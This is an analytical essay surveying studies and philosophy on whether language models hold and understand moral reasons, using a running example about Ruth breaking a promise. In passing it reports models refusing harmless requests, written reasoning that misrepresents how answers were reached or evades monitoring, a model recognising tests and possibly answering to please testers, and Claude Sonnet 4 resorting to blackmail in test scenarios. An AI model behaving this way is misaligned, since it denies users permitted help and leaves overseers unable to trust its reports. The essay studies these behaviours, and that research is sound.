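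Lazar describes *Blind Refusal*, a study with Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali, which comes closer to the change from concert to hospital. People ask a model to help them get around a rule. In some cases, helping would hurt nobody, and either the rule is unjust, illegitimate or absurd or the person has a good claim to an exception. In others, the model would clearly be right to refuse. A model that tracks reasons should help more often in the first kind of case.

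OpenAI's GPT models refused harmful and harmless requests at nearly the same high rates. xAI's Grok also distinguished poorly between them, but it helped with many of both. Claude and Gemini distinguished them noticeably better, although every model sometimes sided too quickly with a bad rule.

The GPT models also refused requests that weren't harmful, which suggests that harm wasn't what made them refuse. In a test with only harmful requests, they would have looked responsible. The refusals of harmless requests are stronger evidence about the reasons behind the models' answers than a stable list of features, because the researchers changed something that should have changed the answer.

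It still doesn't show that the GPT models failed to recognise the exceptions. Lazar attributes their behaviour to later training that makes them defer to authority, and thinks they can do better. A model might be able to explain why a rule is absurd and still refuse to help, in which case its refusal would have little to do with its explanation.

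## Do the reasons a model states produce its own verdicts?

An assistant that says Ruth was wrong because Pete was counting on her has given a good reason, but the word "promised" might have produced its verdict. Its answer could be the same either way, so researchers need more than the answer. They have three ways to check:

| Method | How it would work in Ruth's case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
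| Compare reasons with choices | Ask about many broken promises and see whether the assistant is harsher when it mentions reliance | A reason made up to fit the verdict will also match it |
| Change the reasons | Replace the assistant's written reasoning with an argument that Pete had plenty of help, and see whether the verdict softens | The assistant may follow any argument put in front of it |
| Look inside the model | Find where the network represents Pete's reliance, remove it, and see whether the verdict softens | Researchers may be wrong about what that part of the network represents |

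When researchers only compare reasons with choices, they learn more from a mismatch than from a match. Gwen's reasons always fit her verdicts on Ruth, even though the verdicts come from a grudge.

### Reasons before the choice and after it

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested whether models give different reasons before and after choosing. They wrote 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must decide which of two groups to save. The groups had one to five members and varied in age, gender, fitness and social status, so a model might have to choose between one doctor and five criminals. Models either reasoned step by step before choosing or explained their choice afterward.

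Another model sorted the reasons into 16 types. Eight were consequentialist, meaning that they concerned outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. The other eight were deontological, meaning that they concerned duties, rights or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. Subtracting the deontological share from the consequentialist share gives a score between −1 and 1:

| | Reasons before the choice | Reasons after the choice |
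|---|---|---|
| All cases | 0.052 | 0.230 |
| Age | 0.364 | 0.576 |
| Gender | −0.143 | −0.003 |
| Social status | −0.042 | 0.103 |
| Fitness | 0.028 | 0.243 |
| How often models saved the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before the choice as mainly deontological, but the overall average is close to an even split. The shift is clearer, since in every category the reasons were more consequentialist when the model gave them after choosing. The researchers suspect that when a model chooses first, it relies on learned associations about kinds of people, then justifies the choice by its outcomes.

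However, the order also changed the choices, which could explain the change in reasons. A model that saves the doctor will say that doctors save other people, and this may be why it chose the doctor. Comparing the reasons only where a model made the same choice in both orders would help separate the two explanations. In addition, the researchers checked the sorting against human judgment only for reasons written before the choice.

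Models saved more people when they gave more deontological reasons, probably in part because of how the researchers labeled the reasons. They classed the belief that all lives have equal value as deontological, but that belief supports saving five criminals over one doctor, and models that cited it more often also saved the larger group more often.

The share of each type of reason generally predicted a model's choices better when the model gave its reasons before choosing. Samway and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning before a choice is more faithful to what produced the choice, though they say they can't establish causality. One problem is that they compared models, not individual cases. Suppose a model mentions the number of lives in 80% of cases and saves the larger group in 80% of cases. Those could be the same cases, or the two could overlap in only 60% of all cases, and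 comparing models wouldn't distinguish these possibilities.

The order of the text also doesn't show which reasons are rationalisations. An explanation written after a choice can't have caused it, but it can accurately report what did, as Dale's explanation of his verdict on Ruth did. Reasoning written before the final answer can still defend a verdict the model has already reached. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests for this by counting a model as committing early if it leans towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before adequately weighing the facts. A model that begins by calling Ruth selfish and then considers Pete's situation would probably count, even though it gives its formal verdict last.

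### Mature language in nearly every answer

A model might also give sophisticated reasons that don't fit its choices. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for this in 13 models, using six well-known dilemmas, one of them about a broken promise. Other models sorted more than 600 responses into the stages of moral development proposed by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg:

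| Stages | Typical reasons | Models' responses | People, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Punishment and self-interest | 1% | 15% |
| 3–4 | Social expectations and rules | 13% | 65% |
| 5–6 | Abstract principles | 86% | 20% |

The models used this mature language whether Kasat and colleagues asked for a direct answer, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or told the model to answer as a moral philosopher. Overall, the stage of the reasons agreed fairly well with the choices, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). But a few models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, tended to give reasons from stage 5 or 6 for choices that the researchers considered more typical of stage 3 or 4. The researchers call this "moral decoupling". It was weakest in two large models trained to reason at length, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking.

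If a model argued that lying is always wrong and then chose to lie, its reasons and choice would plainly conflict. A difference in stage between its reasons and its choice is weaker evidence of conflict, because Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, and people can make the same choice for reasons at different stages. Ruth might keep her promise to help Pete move because he would otherwise stop helping her, because friends keep their word, or because he is entitled to plan his day around what she told him. Her choice is the same in each case, so it doesn't reveal her stage.

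Kasat and colleagues also found that each model stayed at nearly the same stage across all six dilemmas, and they conclude that the models weren't really responding to the problems. But a model can give different reasons at the same stage. It might appeal to the right to life when a man steals a drug for his dying wife, and to a patient's autonomy when a doctor considers lying. Both would count as abstract principles, though the model would have picked out a different consideration in each case.

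### "Moral ventriloquism"

Kasat and colleagues call the overall pattern "moral ventriloquism". They propose that later training taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that this language normally reflects.

There is good evidence that models use such language, but much less about where it came from. All 13 models in the study had received further training after pretraining, so there was no base model for comparison. One model tuned for coding used a sparser moral vocabulary, which fits the proposal. But across all the models, the type of further training had no statistically clear effect on the stage of the reasons.

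The researchers acknowledge that they found a correlation and haven't shown that later training caused the pattern. They also admit that their scoring could be circular, because Kohlberg's highest stages resemble the answers that later training rewards.

The language could also come from text prediction. Psychologists, philosophers and their students probably write most of the text about these famous dilemmas, so a base model might continue that text with the same abstract principles. Testing base models on essays about the dilemmas would help show how much of the language comes from later training.

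Even if the proposal is right, the missing development is weak evidence about which reasons produce a model's verdicts. Children may need to pass through simpler kinds of moral reasoning before they reach abstract principles, but a model that learns from adults' writing may not need to. It could still condemn Ruth because Pete was counting on her.

### Condemning an act and then helping with it

*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on harmless taboo acts like those psychologists use to study moral dumbfounding. The models judged the acts much as people do, though slightly more leniently. As with people, their ratings of how wrong an act was followed their ratings of how bothersome it was, not how harmful.

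If a model cited harm as its reason for condemning such an act, this pattern would be some evidence that harm didn't produce its verdict. But the pattern doesn't show that anything bothers the model. A model that had learned how people rate these acts would reproduce the link between being bothered by an act and judging it wrong, even if it wasn't bothered itself.

In a second experiment, GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped with them when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the intent was openly malicious. The researchers treat this as a gap between judgment and action, but condemning an act and helping with it can be consistent, since many people think something is wrong and also that other adults should be free to do it. Perhaps GPT-5's decisions to help depend mainly on malice or harm, while its verdicts depend on something closer to distaste. In that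 case, the reasons it gives for a verdict may be a poor guide to what it will do.

### Replacing a model's reasoning

Changing a model's reasoning can show more about whether its reasons produce its choices than comparing the two. Chiu and colleagues tested three models on 30 dilemmas from their work on *MoReBench*, using arguments that experts had written for each of the two possible actions. They inserted text where the models normally reason before answering, then compared the resulting choices with those the models made after their own reasoning. The content of the inserted text could change the choice. They conclude that written reasoning is moderately faithful in these moral tests.

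The experiment is good evidence that written reasoning can affect a choice, because the dilemma stayed the same while the reasoning changed. It fits Liu and colleagues' earlier finding that correcting the moral foundations in a model's explanation improved its judgments. But it doesn't show that a model's own reasoning usually produces its choice. Colin might change his mind if someone gave him a persuasive argument, whatever had led him to his original verdict.

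An argument for an action also tends to reveal its conclusion, so a model could follow the conclusion and ignore the reasons. Researchers could test for this by comparing how often the model changes its verdict after reading "Ruth was wrong because Pete was counting on her" and after reading "Ruth was wrong because the move was on a Saturday". If the two rates were equal, the content of the reasons would have little effect on the verdict.

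Studies outside ethics give further reason to doubt that a model's stated reasons produce its answers. Turpin et al. (2023), cited by Kasat et al., showed that models can write fluent explanations that misrepresent what led to their answers. Chen et al. (2025) found that the long reasoning Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 write before answering also often doesn't reflect how they reached the answer. A moral version of these studies might add to Ruth's story that a famous philosopher excuses her. If the model's verdict softened but its written reasoning discussed only the concert and the boxes, that reasoning would have left out something that affected the verdict.

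Chiu and colleagues' results on older models may overstate how far written reasoning determines the choices of newer ones. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, a 2026 model from Anthropic, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can reach a verdict on Ruth without writing any steps, the steps it does write may matter less.

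### Moral categories inside the network

Researchers can also look for moral considerations in a model's internal activity. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with probes, the tool that had recovered the board from Othello-GPT. It studied three small base models, so later training can't explain the results. Each probe learned to tell sentences about one of six moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, from similar but neutral sentences. At their best, the probes for all six foundations were nearly perfect, though the tests were small.

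A probe finds a direction in the network's activity along which the moral sentences score higher than the neutral ones. Two directions have a similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. In one model, the six moral directions had an average similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. This suggests that the model distinguishes the foundations but also represents something they share. The shared part may be emotion rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotional. Reblitz-Richardson did not run the same test on emotional sentences with no moral content.

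Probes can also mislead. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They warn that probes, and even some methods for testing causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose connections are still random. By contrast, Reblitz-Richardson's probes were right 51% of the time, about as often as guessing, in a model that had not yet trained on any text. After 5,000 training steps, they were right 97% of the time.

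The directions themselves are less certain. When Reblitz-Richardson derived them again from a separate, published set of moral stories, the new directions had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 to the originals. This is higher than chance would produce in a network that size, but low enough to suggest that each direction depends heavily on the sentences used to find it.

Reblitz-Richardson also studied 300 dilemmas in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse breaks the rules to give a dying patient an unapproved painkiller, which sets care against authority. The directions for the two conflicting foundations accounted for about 12% of a dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for unrelated pairs.

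Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the models represent the conflict itself rather than a judgment that has already resolved it. The evidence is weak because the probes separated dilemmas from neutral text and did not test for a verdict. Much of the remaining 88% may reflect style, since the dilemmas were short stories and the sentences about single foundations were plain statements.

These results add to the earlier evidence that text prediction teaches a model to distinguish kinds of moral concern. They don't show that the model uses the distinctions when it judges a case, because a probe can find information that has no effect on the answer.

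### From finding a representation to changing an answer

An intervention can test whether an internal representation affects what a model does. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* reports one kind, called steering. The researchers found a direction **v** for each of five foundations and added some amount of it, α, to the network's activity **h**:

**h**′ = **h** + α**v**.

They then gave the models a questionnaire that measures how much people care about each foundation. Adding the direction for care should raise a model's score on care, and subtracting it should lower that score. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score rose or fell steadily with the amount added. Steering also changed answers to questions about broader values and political views.

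The effect was present in base models. Later training weakened steering in the four Qwen models, by a factor of about two to four, and strengthened it in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. So a direction that a model learned from text prediction may affect its answers more or less strongly once it becomes an assistant.

This is strong evidence that the directions can affect moral answers, even though the researchers chose the layer in each network where steering worked best. But they measured ratings on questionnaires, not verdicts on cases or the reasons for them. Steering also doesn't show what produces a model's verdict when no one is steering it. Steering a representation of loyalty might make a model harsher towards Ruth even if its unsteered verdict depended entirely on the word "promised".

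Disabling part of a network comes closer to testing what the network normally uses. Kasat and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Schacht and Lanquillon, which used this method to identify groups of artificial neurons that specialise in particular moral foundations. But a foundation is much broader than a reason. "Loyalty" covers both Ruth's promise to Pete and a soldier's duty to a regiment, and it doesn't specify what Ruth did wrong.

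A more direct test would use two versions of Ruth's story, one in which Pete turned down other help and one in which he has six other helpers. Researchers would find the internal activity that represents this difference and copy that activity from the second version into the first. Pete would still have turned down other help in the text, but part of the network would behave as though he had plenty. If the verdict softened, and copying the activity that represents the weather or the day of the week didn't soften it, Pete's reliance would very likely be an operative reason. The Othello researchers did something similar when they edited their network's internal representation of the board.

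### How much of the mechanism researchers can trace

Tracing every step from the story to the verdict would be harder. Lindsey writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

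Cammarata is more optimistic. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together, and that they can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of weights. If this is right, researchers may be able to trace moral verdicts much sooner than Lindsey's account suggests. But knowing what each neuron responds to still wouldn't establish which ones determined the verdict on Ruth.

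*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method, which trains one copy of a model to describe a piece of the model's internal activity in words and another copy to reconstruct the activity from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. While examining Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they sometimes found evidence in the model's internal activity that it represented the situation as a test, although its output hadn't mentioned this.

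This could matter for every moral test described so far. Suppose an assistant recognises Ruth's story as a test and gives the answer it expects the testers to want. It might cite Pete's reliance, which is a good reason, but its actual reason would be that someone is checking its answers. Researchers who compared its stated reasons with its choices would probably find that they matched perfectly.

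### People fail these checks too

The studies of human rationalisation found that people often do badly on similar checks. Doing badly doesn't show that a model lacks operative reasons. A morally relevant feature may have led to its verdict even if the model didn't mention that feature in its explanation.

Suppose researchers change Ruth's story so that Pete has six other helpers. One model had cited Pete's reliance on Ruth, but its verdict stays exactly the same. This gives grounds for doubting that his reliance matters to the verdict, and the stated reason looks like a rationalisation, at least in this case. A second model had said only that people should have integrity, but its verdict softens. Its stated reason is a poor explanation of the verdict, which seems to respond to Pete's situation.

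The comparison with people suggests judging models by what changes their verdicts as well as by what they say, though it doesn't make a model's explanations any more reliable. Psychologists can't make Gwen forget the wedding and read the thread again, but researchers can give a model the same story a thousand times, changing one fact in the text or one part of the network's activity each time.

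## Would a model that predicts moral reasons understand them?

Suppose an assistant passes all these checks. Its verdict on Ruth softens when Pete has six other helpers, it mentions the helpers when someone asks why, and editing the part of the network that represents his reliance on her changes the verdict. Pete's reliance on Ruth would then be the assistant's operative reason. But the assistant might still resemble the clerk with a good rulebook, who needn't see why reliance matters. Philosophers have tried to say what the clerk lacks, mostly while arguing about moral testimony, which means taking someone's word for what is right or wrong.

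### Six abilities

The Oxford philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential answer in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). In one of her examples, Eleanor asks a trustworthy friend about eating meat and believes her when she says it is wrong. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But she couldn't explain why, and she would presumably have to ask her friend about leather too.

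According to Hills, Eleanor lacks moral understanding, which involves a set of abilities. Let *p* be a moral claim and *q* the reason it is true, and let *p*′ and *q*′ be a similar claim and reason. Here, *p* is that Ruth did wrong, and *q* is that Pete had turned down other help because of her promise. For *p*′ and *q*′, suppose Omar agreed to cover a colleague's shift, the colleague bought a plane ticket, and Omar stayed home.

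| Ability | Example | Does predicting arguments reward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why *p* | Colin takes in Gwen's point about Pete | Yes, when replies depend on the explanation |
| Explain why *p* in your own words | Colin puts Gwen's point differently | Yes, because people often reword each other's points |
| Conclude *p*, or probably *p*, from *q* | Pete's situation leads Colin to a verdict on Ruth | Yes, when verdicts follow reasons |
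| Conclude *p*′, or probably *p*′, from *q*′ | The plane ticket leads him to a verdict on Omar | Only if the model generalises |
| Given *p*, give the right explanation, *q* | Told that Ruth did wrong, he works out why | It rewards the writer's explanation, right or wrong |
| Given *p*′, give the right explanation, *q*′ | Told that Omar did wrong, he works out why | Only if the model generalises, and with the same problem |

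Training favours the abilities needed to handle new cases only where a general method takes fewer resources than storing a list of familiar cases. Recent models often handle new written cases well, though few tests have used truly unfamiliar ones.

A model could predict the forum perfectly and still fail the part of the test that requires the right explanation, because a good predictor gives Dale's false explanation a high probability if most posters believe it. Hills treats understanding as factive, meaning that nobody can understand why Ruth did wrong unless she did do wrong.

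Four of the six abilities involve explanations, so a model trained only on verdicts without reasons could learn at most the other two. If Hills is right, a model would need text like moral discourse to learn all six.

### Would the abilities be enough?

Impressive answers are weak evidence of understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating models as human, mentions several studies in which people judged models' answers about moral situations more favorably than other people's. It still counts the models' failures as evidence against robust moral competence. Hills's list is a stricter standard than people's approval because it requires success across related cases.

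A clerk with a big enough book could apparently meet even this standard without understanding anything about promises. Suppose the book lists every broken promise that anyone will ask him about this year, with a verdict, an explanation and several rewordings of each. He could seem to have all six abilities just by looking up the answers. But he would fail on the first case missing from the book. No book could list every possible case, just as none could list every product of two twenty-digit numbers, so if he reliably answered new cases, he would have to be using some kind of method.

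This might still be the wrong method. *The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw, 2024) argues that what a person understands is a relation of support between a consideration and an act. Suppose that Pete was counting on Ruth to help him carry stolen televisions. He relies on her just as much, but that no longer makes it wrong for her to leave him waiting. A model could have every ability on the list and still condemn Ruth, because each ability involves a reason that does explain the verdict. Ruling this out requires a seventh ability, recognising when a familiar reason doesn't support the usual verdict.

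Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, objects that the list is too narrow. Sliwa identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills confuses having this understanding with being able to put it into words. A kind man might see at once that Ruth shouldn't have left Pete stranded, and judge equally well in a hundred other cases, but be unable to explain why when asked. The volunteers who judged Evan more harshly than Dennis without being able to say why may likewise have had some moral understanding.

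If Sliwa is right, a model might gain some moral understanding from verdicts alone, and predicting arguments would matter less. Hills's requirement seems too strong for the tongue-tied man, but it is fair to expect more of a model that writes fluently and was trained on millions of explanations.

### Predicting a reason without accepting it

On Hills's account, as restated in *Moral Testimony* (2013), a person who understands why Ruth did wrong must have the six abilities and also judge that she did wrong and that Pete's reliance is the reason.

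An anthropologist might study a village where people think it is wrong to whistle after dark. After a few years, she can follow the villagers' explanations, restate them in her own words, and predict what they will say about humming. She understands why they condemn whistling, but she doesn't think it is wrong. A base model predicting Gwen and Colin is in much the same position. Training doesn't reward it for accepting either side, because agreeing with Gwen wouldn't help it predict Colin.

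An assistant is different because it answers as one fairly stable character, but whether it judges anything depends on what counts as judging. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, considers the main theories of belief, which define a belief as an internal representation, a pattern of behaviour, or a state with the right causal links to inputs, other mental states and behaviour. Semler argues that none of these theories requires conscious experience, so even if an assistant lacks it, that wouldn't rule out judgment.

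These theories still set demanding conditions. An assistant's judgment that blackmail is wrong should affect what it does when it has material for blackmail, as well as what it says about blackmailers. Claude Sonnet 4's misbehaviour in Anthropic's scenarios is some evidence that it has no settled judgment of this kind, though people also do things they think are wrong. Predicting text could therefore give a model many of the abilities Hills describes without the judgment, which would probably have to come from later training.

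### A student and a proof

Nearly everything an assistant has learned about promises comes from what other people wrote. This doesn't show that it holds its verdicts on testimony, as Eleanor does, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine what the belief now rests on.

Suppose a teacher shows a student how to add the numbers from 1 to 100. He writes them in a row, then writes them backwards underneath. Each of the 100 columns adds up to 101, so the two rows together make 10,100, and one row makes 5,050. The student believes this because her teacher said it. That evening, she notices that each step to the right adds one to the top number and takes one from the bottom number, so the columns must all have the same total. Now she can add the even numbers from 2 to 100 in the same way and get 2,550. If she learned that the teacher had faked his qualifications, she would have no reason to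 doubt either answer.

*testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a philosophy blog post, similarly argues that relying on someone's word about ethics may be less than ideal but needn't stop a person from later understanding why the claim is true. Hills (2019), in *Moral testimony*, distinguishes teaching by transmission, which gives the learner second-hand knowledge, from teaching by propagation, which gives first-hand knowledge. Boyd, in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, argues that testimony can provide moral understanding if it is cooperative rather than deferential.

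Hills thinks people usually acquire moral understanding through practice, as they acquire know-how. Text prediction is more like practice than like Eleanor's conversation, because the model has to predict before training corrects it. But the corrections come from what people wrote, so this practice is only as good as the arguments in that text.

Researchers could test what an assistant's verdict rests on by telling it that 95% of people in a survey excused Ruth. If the verdict rests on testimony, it should change as readily as Eleanor's would if her friend changed his or her mind. If it rests on Pete's situation, it should change less, though widespread disagreement is a reason to check one's reasoning. Later training could also have made the model tend to agree with whatever it is told, so researchers would need to compare this response with its response to a survey about sums.

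Deferring isn't always a fault, either. Hills cites the philosopher Karen Jones's case of Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at spotting it unless it is blatant. Jones thinks he should have been willing to take women's word about what was sexist. A model that similarly misses some kind of wrong might do better to defer to people who can see it.

The comparison with the proof is weaker for the premises of the reasoning. The student can check that 1 + 100 and 2 + 99 are equal. An assistant can check that Pete had turned down other help and was left without any. But its argument also needs a principle, such as "Other things being equal, it is wrong to let down someone you encouraged to rely on you." If the assistant accepts this only because people write as though it were true, its verdict still rests on testimony. Most people probably learned the principle from others too, so anyone who claims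 to now see its truth needs to explain how they can.

### Feeling what is wrong

Most people who read about Ruth think she did wrong and also feel something against her. Sentimentalists argue that such feelings are essential to morality in some way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* distinguishes several versions of the view, none of which entails the others. Explanatory sentimentalists think feelings lead people to their moral thoughts. Metaphysical sentimentalists think moral facts concern the feelings that acts cause or warrant. Epistemic sentimentalists think suitable feelings are central to justifying or understanding moral claims.

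Only the epistemic version directly challenges the idea that a model that feels nothing could understand moral reasons. Even if people reach their moral thoughts through feelings, a model might reach the same thoughts another way. It might also know which acts warrant resentment without resenting anyone. The entry defines sentiments broadly enough to include plans, desires and dispositions, and a model might have some of these without any inner experience.

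Rationalists think moral understanding doesn't require feelings. *The Role of Affect in Moral Grasp and Understanding* illustrates their view with someone who learns that John has committed murder. The person already knows, without observing anything, that murder is wrong, and concludes that John did wrong. On this account, emotion can only distort the reasoning, so a model without feelings might have an advantage.

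In a sentimentalist argument that Semler discusses, the philosopher Raffaele Rodogno compares someone without moral emotions to a blind person with a device that identifies the colour of whatever she touches. The blind person can make most of the inferences about colour that sighted people make, but she can't grasp why blue is calming, because that depends on how blue looks. According to Rodogno, grasping wrongness similarly requires moral emotions. Semler replies that the blind person can learn that blue calms people, and even study why, so it is too strict to say that she lacks the concept of a colour.

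Semler also argues that none of Hills's six abilities requires consciousness. That is plausible, but it answers the sentimentalist only if those abilities are enough for understanding, which an epistemic sentimentalist would deny.

Carissa Véliz, another philosopher Semler discusses, thinks a competent moral agent needn't have felt every kind of pain and only needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are. Semler answers that ordinary sadness doesn't tell a person what depression is like, and that people who have never been refugees can understand why being one matters. These examples show that people can understand experiences very unlike their own, but not that someone with no experiences at all could do so. Semler acknowledges that this part of the argument is speculative.

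Experience may add to moral understanding without being necessary for all of it. Semler suggests that someone betrayed by a friend may understand disloyalty better afterwards, even though he already understood it well enough to avoid being disloyal. If so, a model's lack of feeling would matter more for some reasons than others. Understanding that Pete had no time to find another helper seems to require little experience, while understanding how humiliating it was for him to send the van away might require more.

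The case for requiring motivation is weaker, because Ruth may have understood perfectly well why she should help Pete and gone to the concert anyway. A sentimentalist could insist that she must at least have felt some reluctance. Semler replies that a desire can be a state that combines with beliefs to produce action, without involving any feeling, and that an agent without consciousness could in this sense want other people to do well.

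Lazar asks whether a morally competent AI without feelings would be a counterexample to sentimentalism. Such an AI would count against the claim that nobody can judge well without feelings of their own. But it would have learned from people who felt resentment, shame and pity, and whose feelings affected what they wrote. An explanatory sentimentalist could therefore say that the AI's moral competence still depends on those people's feelings.

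### Being answerable for a reason

Colin can ask Gwen to justify what she says. The American philosopher Robert Brandom built a theory of language around exchanges like this, which he calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. *Inferences and Modal Vocabulary* (2020) explains that people who make a claim commit themselves to being able to justify it, and may be entitled to it if they have a reason. Calling a figure rectangular commits you to calling it polygonal. A red sky in the morning only entitles a sailor to say that a storm is probable, and a rising barometer can remove that entitlement. Gwen's reason is more like the red sky, since news of six other helpers would undermine it.

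Brandom thinks the players keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and doing something similar helps a model predict a thread. Once Colin has conceded that an hour's notice was shabby, a good predictor should expect him not to call it generous two posts later, and expect Gwen to object if he does.

But a model may represent the score without taking part in the scorekeeping. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that models produce candidate moves and humans decide whether they count, because real scorekeeping requires participants who hold each other accountable. Sparrow et al. (2025) go further in *The Testimony Gap*. Following Brandom, they treat assertion as an action and conclude that only a moral agent can give or evaluate reasons. If machines can't be held responsible for what they do, this also limits when their outputs can give people reasons for belief.

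The objection shows more about giving reasons than about understanding them. A tennis commentator keeps score and explains why a shot was a mistake. The commentator can't lose a point, but nobody would conclude from this that they don't understand tennis. A model might likewise understand why Ruth did wrong without being able to assert it in Brandom's sense.

Whether machines could ever be responsible is also disputed. Semler argues that an agent without consciousness could be, if it acted for moral reasons, but doesn't think simple chatbots qualify. Users do challenge assistants, and an assistant may correct itself when a user points out that it contradicted an earlier answer. But if Pete loses a friend because of its bad advice, it can't make amends as Ruth could, and the company that runs it has to answer for the advice instead.

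### Words learned from other words

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised a more basic doubt in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. They imagine two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict the replies, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. The octopus handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered bears or sticks, so it can't work out a useful answer.

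Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what speakers intend to communicate with them, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on words gets one side of this relation, so they conclude it can't learn meaning. If they are right, a base model trained on millions of uses of the word "promise" has learned only how people use it alongside other words. It wouldn't understand what a promise is, so it couldn't understand why breaking one is wrong.

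Current assistants can give sensible advice about bears because people have written a great deal about them. Bender and Koller could say that sensible advice still doesn't show that the assistant grasps meaning. But the objection would then not imply any particular failure, so experiments could hardly count for or against it.

Brandom's work also suggests a different theory of meaning, in which a word gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) proposes that this theory may explain meaning in language models better than theories based on reference to the world. The proposal suits "promise" better than "bear", because people constantly write about much of what there is to know about promises: they bind the person who makes them, the other person can release that person from them, and an emergency can excuse breaking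 them.

Someone who understands promises must also be able to recognise one, for example when Pete asks Ruth whether he can count on her and she just nods. A written case usually states that a promise was made, so Lazar's group has labelled 190 first-person video clips to test models on less processed material. Training on images, video or the results of actions would also weaken the objection, because the model would no longer learn from words alone.

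Connecting words to the world wouldn't be enough, though. Poibeau points out in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model may refer to things correctly and still say false things about them. A model could know who Ruth and Pete are and still repeat Dale's mistake.

### Does the text already contain morality?

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, take nearly the opposite view from Bender and Koller. They argue that a base model already grasps morality "in concept", provided it faithfully represents the society that produced its training text.

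Their argument starts from a theory of meaning on which one experience means another by picking it out, as a loud noise means danger to an animal. On this theory, a concept consists entirely of such links. A child learns what fairness is by connecting the word with effort, reward, norms and what people deserve, and later uses of "that's unfair" draw on all of these.

On this view, values are social objects that a whole society makes and keeps revising. No individual grasps all the links, because each person sees only part of the society. All text together contains far more of them, so Pock and colleagues treat a large model as a small-scale copy of society's system of meanings. They consider the model's lack of a body almost an advantage, since a body would tie it to one point of view.

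If a model judges that there is nothing wrong with helping a friend spread fake news, developers would normally treat the judgment as a mistake and correct it. Pock and colleagues suggest that it may instead reveal a moral outlook that some people hold. They describe later training as chiselling away the moral systems already in the model until mostly the developers' values remain. But they accept that some of this training is necessary, because the society reflected in the training text is unjust and because text leaves out cultures that pass on their traditions by word of mouth.

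Their account is a good description of what an ideal predictor might learn, which is everything people mean by "fair" and every side of their disputes about it. Hills requires more than this. Knowing that some people think a lifelong friend deserves help with a lie, and that others think the public deserves the truth, isn't the same as understanding why spreading the lie is wrong.

Pock and colleagues could answer that Hills assumes there is a single correct view, when there are only many social ones. But that would make it unclear what they mean when they call society unjust. If they mean only that it is unjust by some of its own standards, a defender of the existing order could reply that it is just by others. A complete record of what people mean by justice leaves something out if they mean more than that.

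Their reason for treating language as the best guide to moral truth is also weak. They argue that written ideals are a better guide than conduct because people have done terrible things in the name of good values. But people have also defended terrible things in writing, and the model trains on those defences too.

### If moral truth causes nothing

In *The Nature of Morality* (1977), the philosopher Gilbert Harman compared two observations. In the first, a physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The best explanation of this observation includes a proton that made the trail. In the second, you turn a corner, see children setting a cat on fire, and immediately judge that the act is wrong. Harman argued that your upbringing and moral outlook, along with what the children are doing, fully explain your judgment, so whether the act really is wrong seems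 to add nothing to the explanation.

Harman was asking what evidence people have for moral claims, but the challenge applies directly to a text predictor. Let *T* be a text, *B* everything its writers believe and feel, and *M* the moral truth about what they discuss. If moral truth affects the text only through the writers, or doesn't affect it at all, then

*P*(*T* | *B*, *M*) = *P*(*T* | *B*).

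In words, once a predictor knows what the writers believe and feel, also knowing who is right doesn't improve its predictions.

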